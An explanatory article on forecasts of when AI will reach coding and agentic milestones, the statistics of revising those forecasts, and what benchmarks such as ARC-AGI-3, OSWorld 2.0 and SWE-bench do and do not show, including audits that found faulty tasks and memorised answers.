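# When AI will reach coding and agentic milestones: the forecasts, and how new models have changed them

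## What the milestones are and how forecasts of them work

AI timeline forecasts give dates and probabilities for abilities that AI systems do not yet have, such as writing all of a company's software or finishing a month of work without help. The forecasters include researchers at AI companies, academics who answer surveys, competitive forecasters and a few small nonprofits. They follow the test results for each new model, and some publish revised dates every few months. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, supplies much of the data. The AI Futures Project, a research group, publishes some of the most detailed forecasts. It became known through *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in which AI takes over AI research during 2027.

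METR reported on 5 November 2026 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had made roughly two years' worth of progress in one year, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). Five days later, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast for the automation of AI research forward into 2027. The meaning of such a date depends on exactly how the milestone is defined and how much probability the forecast gives to earlier and later dates.

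### Models, agents and tests

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given date, whether or not it is on sale. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a company can pass a milestone months before outsiders can test for it.

An agent is an AI model that acts over many steps with tools such as a terminal, a browser or a code editor. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) describes the abilities involved as planning, using tools and working autonomously toward a goal over extended periods. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, turns that text into actions, returns the results to the model and keeps a memory of the work. The same model can score quite differently in two harnesses, so a claim that a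 model has reached a milestone is incomplete without the name of the harness.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. As models improve, scores bunch up near the maximum, which is called saturation, and researchers then write a harder test whose scores are not comparable with the old ones. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that forecasters cannot extrapolate scores for the models of 2035, because the tests that would challenge those models do not exist yet.

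Most benchmarks consist of verifiable tasks, which a computer can check quickly, such as writing code that must pass a set of tests. Models also improve fastest on these tasks, because companies train them by trial and error and need an automatic check to reward the right attempts. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, puts verifiable software tasks that need no new ideas in their own category. He had seen AI systems complete very large projects of this kind in only moderately sophisticated harnesses. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that automatically graded tests favour well-defined problems over messy real work, even within computer science. Both can be right, and a good part of the disagreement over dates comes from how far each forecaster trusts results on verifiable tasks as a guide to performance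 on messier work.

### Scores, task lengths and jobs

The simplest milestone is a score on a named test. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard questions by experts from more than 100 fields. Bengio and colleagues report that the best systems answered about 5% of them correctly at the start of 2025 and about 25% by October. A forecaster can ask when the score will pass 90%. That question has a clear answer, but the score may pass 90% without much changing in the world. Second Thoughts reports that by 2018 language models had beaten humans on a reading comprehension test and were still useless for most things.

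A second kind of milestone is based on task length. METR times skilled people on each task, then works out the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50% or 80%. That length is the model's time horizon. Time horizons put easy and hard tests on a common scale, which percentage scores cannot do. One such milestone is an 80% success rate on tasks that take a person a month. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt judged that AI was unlikely to reach this milestone by the start of 2028.

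The milestones that make headlines are about AI replacing a job. The AI Futures Project uses three of these, and defines them in odd ways that are hard to guess from their names.

- **Automated Coder (AC).** AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) places it at the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The test compares two losses. Human coders could still be useful alongside the AI on the day the company passes it. An earlier and stricter wording, in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), has the AI matching the output of a human coding staff that works without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power.
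- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).** Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, put it roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world working without AI. What SAR adds to AC is "research taste", meaning skill at choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI).** This is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland and colleagues gloss it as AI that can automate all white-collar work.

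AI companies tend to define their milestones more loosely. OpenAI says it is making "strong progress" toward an AI researcher, due by March 2028, that can advance deep learning and alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). That description names no human team to compare the system with, so observers in 2028 could disagree about whether the same system meets it. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual abilities at or above those of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to define this more precisely before giving reasons for scepticism.

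There is no agreed way to convert between the three sorts of milestone. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they do not know what time horizon corresponds to AC, or whether any finite one does. A forecast can therefore change even when the measured trend does not. In early 2026, for example, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for AC from three years to one because a new Claude model had impressed him.

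Because forecasts refer to different milestones, two people can name different years and still agree. Suppose one says 2028 and means AC, and the other says 2031 and means TED-AI. If both expect TED-AI to follow AC by three years, their forecasts are the same. Kokotajlo gave 2030 for AC and 2031 for SAR on the same day in December 2025. It also isn't always clear who has "shorter timelines", since one commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* expected AC sooner than Eli Lifland, a co-author of the forecasts, did, but TED-AI later. Survey wording can make an even larger difference. One 2023 survey of AI academics produced a median of 2047 under one definition of full automation and 2116 under another. Zvi Mowshowitz, on his newsletter thezvi, lists other events that people may be forecasting, including the first effects on the physical world and the point at which human decisions can no longer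 change the outcome.

### Medians, intervals and conditions

A forecast of when a milestone will arrive spreads probability over many dates. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of having arrived. An interval shows how wide the spread is. An 80% interval, for example, runs from the date by which the forecaster thinks that chance is 10% to the date by which it is 90%.

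Lifland's December 2025 forecast for AC is skewed late, as is usual. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085, so the median is five years after the 10th percentile but more than fifty years before the 90th. The skew arises partly because a milestone cannot arrive in the past but can slip for decades if current methods stall. The AI Futures Project, answering a reader's question, added that growth in computing power and the research workforce is likely to slow over time, so the same uncertainty about how much progress AC requires spreads over more calendar years.

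A long right tail makes the median later than the mode, the single most likely year. For example, an invented forecast might give 10% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 12% to 2029, with the remaining 43% spread thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability reaches only 45% by the end of 2028, so the median falls in 2029.

A note added to *AI 2027* in November 2025 explains that 2027 had been the team's most likely year (the mode) at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before the scenario came out. When the group published a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared the old mode with the new median and reported the gap as a change of mind. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI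 2027* called the comparison wrong but acknowledged that the group had not displayed its old medians prominently. The group's forecasts had moved later, but by less than the newspapers implied.

Many forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues, for example, expect SAR in 2027 "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". To turn this into an unconditional forecast, a reader has to estimate how likely a slowdown is and how likely SAR would be if one happened. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of SAR by some date is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and that the chance of a slowdown is 25%. The unconditional forecast is then 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 10%, or 47.5%. The difference between the two forecasts matters more than it did in 2025, now that Anthropic's chief executive has called for a global voluntary slowdown and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have backed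 the idea. If a slowdown does happen, the conditional forecast can't be scored, because its condition wasn't met.

### How much one new model should change a forecast

Here is an invented example of updating. A forecaster gives a 50% chance to each of two hypotheses: the best model's time horizon doubles every 4 months, or it doubles every 7 months. The best horizon so far is 5 hours. Four months later, a company releases a model with a measured horizon of 12 hours.

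She expected one doubling, to 10 hours, on the fast hypothesis and 4/7 of a doubling, to about 7.4 hours, on the slow one. The new model is 1.26 doublings above the old one, which is 0.26 doublings more than she expected on the fast hypothesis and 0.69 more than on the slow one.

How much this tells her depends on how far single models scatter around the trend. Some releases are lucky, and the measurement is rough. Say the scatter follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. The two misses are then 0.38 and 0.99 standard deviations. The likelihood ratio, which is the probability density of the result under the fast hypothesis divided by its density under the slow one, is

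exp[(0.99² − 0.38²) / 2] ≈ 1.5.

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 1 become 1.5 to 1, and the probability of the fast hypothesis rises from 50% to about 60%.

The update is only ten points, even though the model more than doubled the record in four months, because of the noise. With a scatter of 0.3 doublings, the same result would have taken her to about 91%. A second release that favoured the fast hypothesis by the same ratio, with independent noise, would bring the odds to 2.3 to 1, or 70%. Greenblatt reasoned this way in early 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both well exceeded his expectations, but he did not count that as much of an update by itself, because some models are bound to be large jumps. He updated further when the next model, Opus 4.6, beat his expectations again. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps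 to accuracy*, found that forecasters who revise in small steps are more accurate.

Forecasters should revise their forecasts substantially when a result was very unlikely beforehand. If the new model in the example had measured 40 hours, the arithmetic would have put the fast hypothesis at 87%. But even under the fast hypothesis, a result that high had only about a 1 in 500 chance, so the forecaster should start to question whether both of her hypotheses are wrong.

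In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project took METR's report to imply that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts had given a speed-up that large by November less than a 4% chance. They moved their forecast dates substantially and looked for the fault in their model, but reached no firm conclusion. One reason for caution in revising the forecasts is that the 1.7 estimate is uncertain. METR put the overall speed-up at about 2 and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

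### Revisions that a forecaster can see coming

Probability theory limits how forecasters can expect to revise their forecasts. According to LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, for every expectation of evidence there is an equal and opposite expectation of counter-evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 50% chance of arriving by some date. She thinks the next model has a 20% chance of being spectacular, and that a spectacular model would raise her forecast to 80%. An ordinary model must then lower it to 42.5%, because 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 42.5% = 50%. Greenblatt applied this principle after GPT-5. He had thought unusually fast progress in 2025 quite plausible, and when it did not come, he counted its absence as a reason for later dates.

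The popular version of the rule is that forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their own next revision. If they can, they should "just go ahead and update now", according to the Alignment Forum. Kokotajlo came close to breaking this rule in December 2025, when he wrote that he had private information, planned to revisit his forecast in one to three months, and expected to move its dates somewhat earlier, as he later did.

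The popular version is a little too strong, because a rational forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of her next revision. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points out that only the average of her possible future probabilities has to equal her current one, and a small decline can be much more likely than a large rise. Suppose she gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within ten months, spread evenly at 1% a month. After a month without it, the probability is 9 in 99, or about 9.1%. She could have said beforehand, with 99% confidence, that her next revision would be downward. She has still made no error, since the 1% chance of a jump to certainty balances the 99% chance of a small decline. Similarly, she should expect her median date to move a little later each month that the milestone doesn't arrive.

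A run of revisions in one direction is therefore a reason to suspect a flaw in the forecasting, but it doesn't prove one. The run may come from a lopsided probability distribution. This can also explain a run toward earlier dates, if the forecaster gave some probability to a break in the trend and the break keeps not happening. The run may be luck. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, four in a row will share a direction one time in eight. Or the forecaster may be underreacting, adjusting only partly to each piece of news and making the rest of the adjustment later.

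In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz argues that anyone who made a major update on METR's November report had probably made a mistake earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the same acceleration for months. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) gives this some support, describing a community whose worst fears have moved from perhaps a decade away to the next few years. But Wiblin (2026) recounts that expected dates came sharply forward in early 2025, after OpenAI's first reasoning models, then moved back in the second half of the year to later than where they had started. If forecasters had only been slow to update, their dates would have kept moving in the same direction. A large update also doesn't prove an earlier mistake, since events that deserve a 4% probability still happen one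 time in twenty-five.

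## Visual puzzles, games and computer use

Forecasters also watch tests that have little to do with coding. The ARC-AGI puzzles measure how well a solver works out unfamiliar rules. OSWorld 2.0 measures whether an agent can finish an hour or two of office work on a desktop computer. Scores on both rose steeply during 2026, but the size of the increase depends on the harness and on whether unfinished work earns credit.

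### Grid puzzles

AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs the ARC-AGI series. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the grids have at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and the rules draw only on basic notions such as what counts as an object.

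In an invented puzzle of this kind, a shape turns red if it encloses a hole and blue if it doesn't. The solver has to work out this rule from three pairs of grids. In the first pair, the input is a black grid with two grey shapes, a ring of eight cells around an empty centre and a bar of two cells. In the output, the ring is red and the bar is blue, which would also fit a rule that large shapes turn red. The second pair rules out size, because a ring of eight cells turns red and a solid block of sixteen turns blue. In the third pair, a complete ring turns red and a ring with a gap in one side turns blue. The solver is then given a new grid containing a large rectangular outline, an L and a ring with a gap, and must colour the outline red and the other two blue. A single wrong cell fails the task.

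Every task has a new rule, so memorised answers don't help. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules in one task. The invented puzzle would be more like an ARC-AGI-2 task if a marker in the corner determined whether red and blue swapped, and every red shape then had to slide to the edge. People take an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 on an ARC-AGI-2 task.

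Training larger models on more text barely raised scores on ARC-AGI-1. Scores rose in late 2024, once models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 began to reason at length before answering. The ARC Prize Foundation suspects that later models were trained on this type of puzzle, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's number codes for colours, although the prompt had not mentioned them. A company can generate millions of similar puzzles, check the answers automatically and train on the correct ones. A high score after such training is weaker evidence that a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

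### Learning a game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the still grids with small turn-based games. The solver sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. It is told only that it is playing a game and should win.

The solver therefore starts by experimenting. It presses a key, sees which cells change and infers what it controls. It also has to guess the goal, and learns that it guessed right when the level ends. The first level is easy enough that random moves sometimes win it, and later levels combine what the solver learned in earlier ones. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes OpenAI's flagship model playing a maze game with guards and moving patrols. Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze, then one for combat, then one to predict the patrols.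 This was a special run in which the model could execute its own code, which the official harness doesn't allow.

The score compares the number of moves the solver makes with the number people need. Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the solver's own count. Then

level score = min(1.15, (h/a)²).

*VISTA* (2026), a paper about a harness for these games, takes this form from the official scoring program. The foundation's paper prints the cap inside the square, which doesn't fit the maximum of 115% it states. The baseline is roughly the median number of moves among first-time players who finished the level. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for any length of time between them.

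The levels of a five-level game have weights of 1 to 5, and an unfinished level scores zero. Suppose a model matches the human baseline on level 1, needs twice as many moves as the baseline on levels 2 and 3, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.25, so its game score is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25) / 15, or 15%, even though it finished three of the five levels. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels finished, here 40%, so using very few moves on easy levels can't make up for missing the hard ones.

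When the foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of about ten testers finished each one, not that a typical person scores 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but the squared penalty makes a low figure plausible.

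### The scores since each launch

The table gives high scores for each version. The cost per game is the cost of the whole run divided by the 55 games in the semi-private set, which the foundation keeps for testing commercial models. The most recent ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 figures are from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Benchmark | Date | Score | System, and cost where known |
|---|---|---|---|
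| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | about 20% | winner of the first public contest |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | 53.5% | best contest result |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | 97.5% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | September 2026 | 98.5% | GPT-6 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | 3.0% | first point of the extrapolation below |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3 February 2026 | 72.9% | second point of the extrapolation below |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | 92.5% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
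| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | 95.0% | GPT-6 Astra |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | March 2026 | 0.50% | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | July 2026 | 7.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | July 2026 | 30.2% | Claude Opus 5 |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | September 2026 | 62.7% | GPT-6 Astra, about $475 a game |
| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter harness | September 2026 | 99.9% | GPT-6 Astra, about $340 a game |

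The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra had matched people in the number of moves, but it was still more than 25 times as expensive.

Some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may also come from training on similar games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5's gain over its predecessor was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. When one game combined its rules in an unfamiliar way, Opus 5 scored below the older model. These results are consistent with training on similar games but don't prove it, and ARC Prize credits the ARC-AGI-3 gain to better reasoning.

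### Why Astra has two scores

ARC Prize published both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores on the same day. They differ mainly in what the model could remember.

The dispute began in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. OpenAI reviewed the attempts and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings from its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

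The foundation had good reasons to test models with a bare harness. In its early tests, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on one game without help and 97.1% with a harness that researchers at Duke University had built for games of this kind. On another game it scored 0.0% either way. The researchers had supplied a strategy that didn't transfer to the second game. But keeping a model's own reasoning adds no knowledge of the games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use, provided that the settings and costs are clearly reported.

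ARC Prize now reports scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the model's maker designed for it. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness at the highest reasoning effort, and 99.9% with the adapter at a lower effort. The difference in effort explains little of the gap, because Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapter at every setting, even with extra reasoning switched off.

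Astra scored 99.9% when it kept its train of thought, so it can learn these games in as few moves as people. Human testers kept theirs too, which arguably makes this the fairer comparison with people. Astra scored only 62.7% when it relied on written notes, which are a poor substitute for that memory. ARC Prize thinks a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage under the Standard conditions, which are also the ones to use for comparing companies or drawing a trend. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the many reports, including The Next Web's own, that set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8%. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large for about two months.

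A forecast that "AI will score 95% on ARC-AGI-3" was therefore correct in September 2026 under one harness but not yet under the other. The adapter score is a better guide to what companies can do with AI, since companies use models with their memory features on. Neither score measures performance on open-ended work. ARC Prize notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and it doesn't claim that Astra is AGI.

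Other harness claims deserve more caution. Strands Agents, a vendor of software for building agents, reported that Opus 5 scored 99.95% in the company's own harness, compared with an official score of 30.16%. The foundation does not accept scores on the public games as evidence of progress, because developers can study those games. It has released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

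### Commercial video games

General models have also finished commercial games. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat *Pokémon FireRed* from screen images alone and *Slay the Spire* by operating a computer, both on public streams. It also finished a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which came out after the model's training data ended. According to Strands Agents, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 also beat *FireRed* from screenshots.

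These runs show that a model can keep working toward a goal through a very long sequence of actions. They are weaker evidence about learning, because there are many guides to *FireRed* online. The *Slay the Spire 2* run avoids part of that problem, though the first game in the series is well documented. Nobody has put these runs on a common scale with a human baseline and a count of failed attempts, so they can't be used to measure a trend. But Sol's 7.8% looked suspicious in comparison, which led OpenAI to examine the harness.

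### Office work on a desktop

The original OSWorld benchmark gave agents short tasks on a real desktop, which take a person a median of about two minutes. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of the tasks in a checked version of that benchmark. On XLANG Lab's harder successor, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the same model completed only 20.6%.

The new benchmark has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. In one of them, the agent files an expense claim. It has to follow a guide, find the right amounts among messy receipts, match them to bank records and recover an employee's details from an old report. Halfway through, it receives an email that changes the task, and it can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user, who is simulated by another AI model.

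A program checks the final state of the computer against about 27 checkpoints per task. A task is fully completed only if every checkpoint passes. The partial score is the average share of credit earned, so an agent can score well while completing few tasks. Opus 4.8 fully completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%.

| Date (2026) | System | Full completion | Partial score | Conditions |
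|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | benchmark team's run, about $72 a task |
| June | GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | benchmark team's run, about $26 a task |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | not published | 62.6% | OpenAI's run |
| August | Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2% | 53.3% | developers' run |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | not published | 72.6% | OpenAI's run, offline tasks only |
| September | Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic's run, modified tasks and grading |

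The July row is from Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a page that tracks public results, and the August row is from *Qwen-CUA* (2026). The Fable figures are from a later edition of the tracker, and Steel.dev warns that they aren't directly comparable with official runs.

Astra's 72.6% is a partial score, not the share of tasks it finishes, and that share can't be calculated from it. If the 27 checkpoints passed or failed independently, an agent would need to pass about 97.5% of them to finish half its tasks, and an agent that passed 54.8% would almost never finish one. Real agents do better because their failures cluster in certain tasks, but the amount of clustering varies. Simular, which helped create the benchmark, reports that its own agent has a partial score of 73.0%, almost the same as Astra's, and fully completes 28.25% of tasks. Fable 5.1's partial score was five points higher,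 and it fully completed 41.7%.

Partial progress is useful for milestones where a person checks and finishes the work, but forecasts that agents will replace office workers depend on full completion. In June, completion rates fell sharply as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 finished 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes, but none of the models in the comparison finished a task longer than 163 minutes. The models could operate the software but failed because they lost track of requirements, missed messages that arrived during the job, guessed when they should have asked and didn't check their work. The September scores suggest progress on some of these problems, but they aren't broken down by task length.

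### Extrapolating a score that cannot pass 100%

A straight line through percentage scores soon gives impossible answers. On ARC-AGI-2, a line through 3.0% in mid-May 2025 and 72.9% on 3 February 2026 passes 100% in mid-May 2026. Forecasters usually fit a logistic curve instead, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off below the ceiling:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + bt))).

Here p is the score as a fraction, t is time, b sets the speed of the rise and a sets its date. The logit, which is the logarithm of the odds of success, turns this curve into a straight line:

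logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + bt.

On this scale, a step from 50% to 73% is about as large as one from 88% to 95%. The calculation for ARC-AGI-2 is below.

- logit(0.030) = −3.48
- logit(0.729) = 0.99
- logit(0.95) = 2.94

The logit rose by 4.47 in 264 days, or about 0.0169 a day. At that rate, the remaining 1.95 needed to reach 95% would take 116 days, until late May 2026. OpenAI reported 95.0% for Astra in early September, more than three months later. By then the trend line had reached 99%, so Astra failed 5% of tasks, five times the projected 1%.

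Two points can't show how much individual results vary around the trend, and the 72.9% may have been a lucky or unusually expensive result. The calculation also assumes a ceiling of 100%. If 4% of the tasks had faulty answers, so that scores levelled off at 96%, the same two points would imply that scores reach 95% in mid-August. A ceiling that low is hypothetical, because the foundation had people solve every ARC-AGI-2 task, but other benchmarks have had many faulty questions.

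Very low scores are even less useful, because a small error in one can change the forecast by months. Suppose, with invented dates, that the best score on a new test is 0.5% and two months later it is 1.5%. The logistic line reaches 50% about seven and a half months after the second score. If the first score had been 0.25%, the wait would be under five months, and if it had been 1.0%, it would be 20 months. Errors of this size do occur. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported a score of 0.25% for Opus 4.6 at launch, and the foundation's revised paper of April reports 0.50% for the same model.

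A low ARC-AGI-3 score may not reflect any ability to solve the harder levels. In a five-level game, a model that matched people on the tutorial level and finished no others would score 1/15, or 6.7%. Every official score before GPT-5.6 Sol was below that, so models could have earned those scores without any progress on the harder levels. The scores therefore can't show when models will master those levels, and forecasters who saw 0.5% in the spring couldn't use that score to choose between 2026 and 2030.

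### Open forecasts and the lifespan of the tests

After GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* informally extended the trend and concluded that models would saturate the benchmark by the end of 2026. Astra did so in September with the Provider Adapter. The forecast is still open under the Standard harness, where a logistic curve through Opus 5's 30.2% on 24 July and Astra's 62.7% on 3 September reaches 95% in mid-November. Starting the curve from Sol's score instead gives a date in October. EconoTimes (2026) was still reporting 62.7% as Astra's Standard score on 28 October, but Google and OpenAI both released new models that week, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*, so Astra may no longer hold the record.

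The designers always expected to replace their tests, and their paper, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls the gap between AI and people a moving target. Published in January 2026, it presented ARC-AGI-3 as a test of new abilities such as exploration, planning and memory, but gave no date for when models would acquire them. Before the launch, the designers expected AI to keep needing many more moves than people, even on games it could solve. But with the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

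Each version of ARC-AGI has remained a useful test for less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 lasted about five years. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90% within about 16 months of its release, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 reached 99.9% with the adapter in less than six months. ARC Prize is now considering how to test open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself.

The ARC-AGI-2 milestone has proved much harder to reach on limited hardware. The foundation's public contest restricts the hardware that entrants can use, and it set a grand-prize threshold of 85%. The winning team in 2025 scored 24%. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) reports a score of 31.53% on the contest leaderboard from combining that team's neural network with a program that searches for explicit rules.

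## Coding benchmarks and combined capability indices

Coding tests are more relevant than puzzles to the Automated Coder milestone, because many of their tasks come from real software projects. The best known, SWE-bench, tests whether a model can fix reported bugs. During 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support from one version of SWE-bench and then from its replacement, after finding that many of the tasks had faulty tests.

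### Fixing a reported bug

One SWE-bench task comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. A bug report described how Django's login function queried the database even when there was no username to look up. The model receives that report and Django's code from just before the fix. It has to find the responsible function and write a patch, a list of lines to add and remove. The human developers' patch added two lines that make the function stop early if the username or password is missing.

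A program then applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests the model hasn't seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. For this bug, a test could attempt a login without a username and count the database queries. The second set passes on the old code and must still pass, so a patch that avoids the query by breaking ordinary logins fails. The model solves the task only if every test passes.

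SWE-bench came out in 2023 with tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some of the original tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and kept 500. It published these as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024, and AI companies made the benchmark a standard part of their model announcements. Scores rose quickly at first, but the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

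### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

The audit covered the 138 of 500 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require a detail that the task description omits. For example, the tests for a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that gives the function any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check features that the description omits. In one of these, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had fixed three bugs at once, and the tests check all three, but the description mentions only one. Another 5.1% of the audited tasks have other problems.

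About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the full set, are faulty. If a model can't pass any of them by ordinary problem-solving, its highest possible score is 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. A model that scores 90% would then have passed at least 32 tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. It might occasionally guess a hidden function name, but it is much more likely to have memorized some of the answers than to have guessed correctly 32 times. The limit isn't exact, because OpenAI considered some of the faulty tasks extremely difficult rather than impossible. The other 362 tasks may also have faults, but o3 solved them consistently, so their tests accept some solutions.

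OpenAI found direct evidence that models remembered some of the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning stated that Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task. Each model reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote the two-line Django login fix from memory after seeing a fragment of the bug report.

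Memory also makes scores below 84% hard to interpret. Suppose one model scores 80% by solving 400 sound tasks, and another scores 80% by solving 369 sound tasks and 31 faulty ones. The first solved 96% of the sound tasks and the second only 88%.

The faulty tasks may also explain why progress seemed to slow. On the logit scale used for ARC-AGI-2, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is about three and a half times as large if the highest achievable score is 83.6% rather than 100%. Models may have kept improving while few solvable tasks were left. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

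### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI, a data company, built SWE-bench Pro with longer and more varied tasks. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 731 public tasks in four programming languages. The best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, AI agents inspected them and ran their code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A separate review by five software engineers per task found 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

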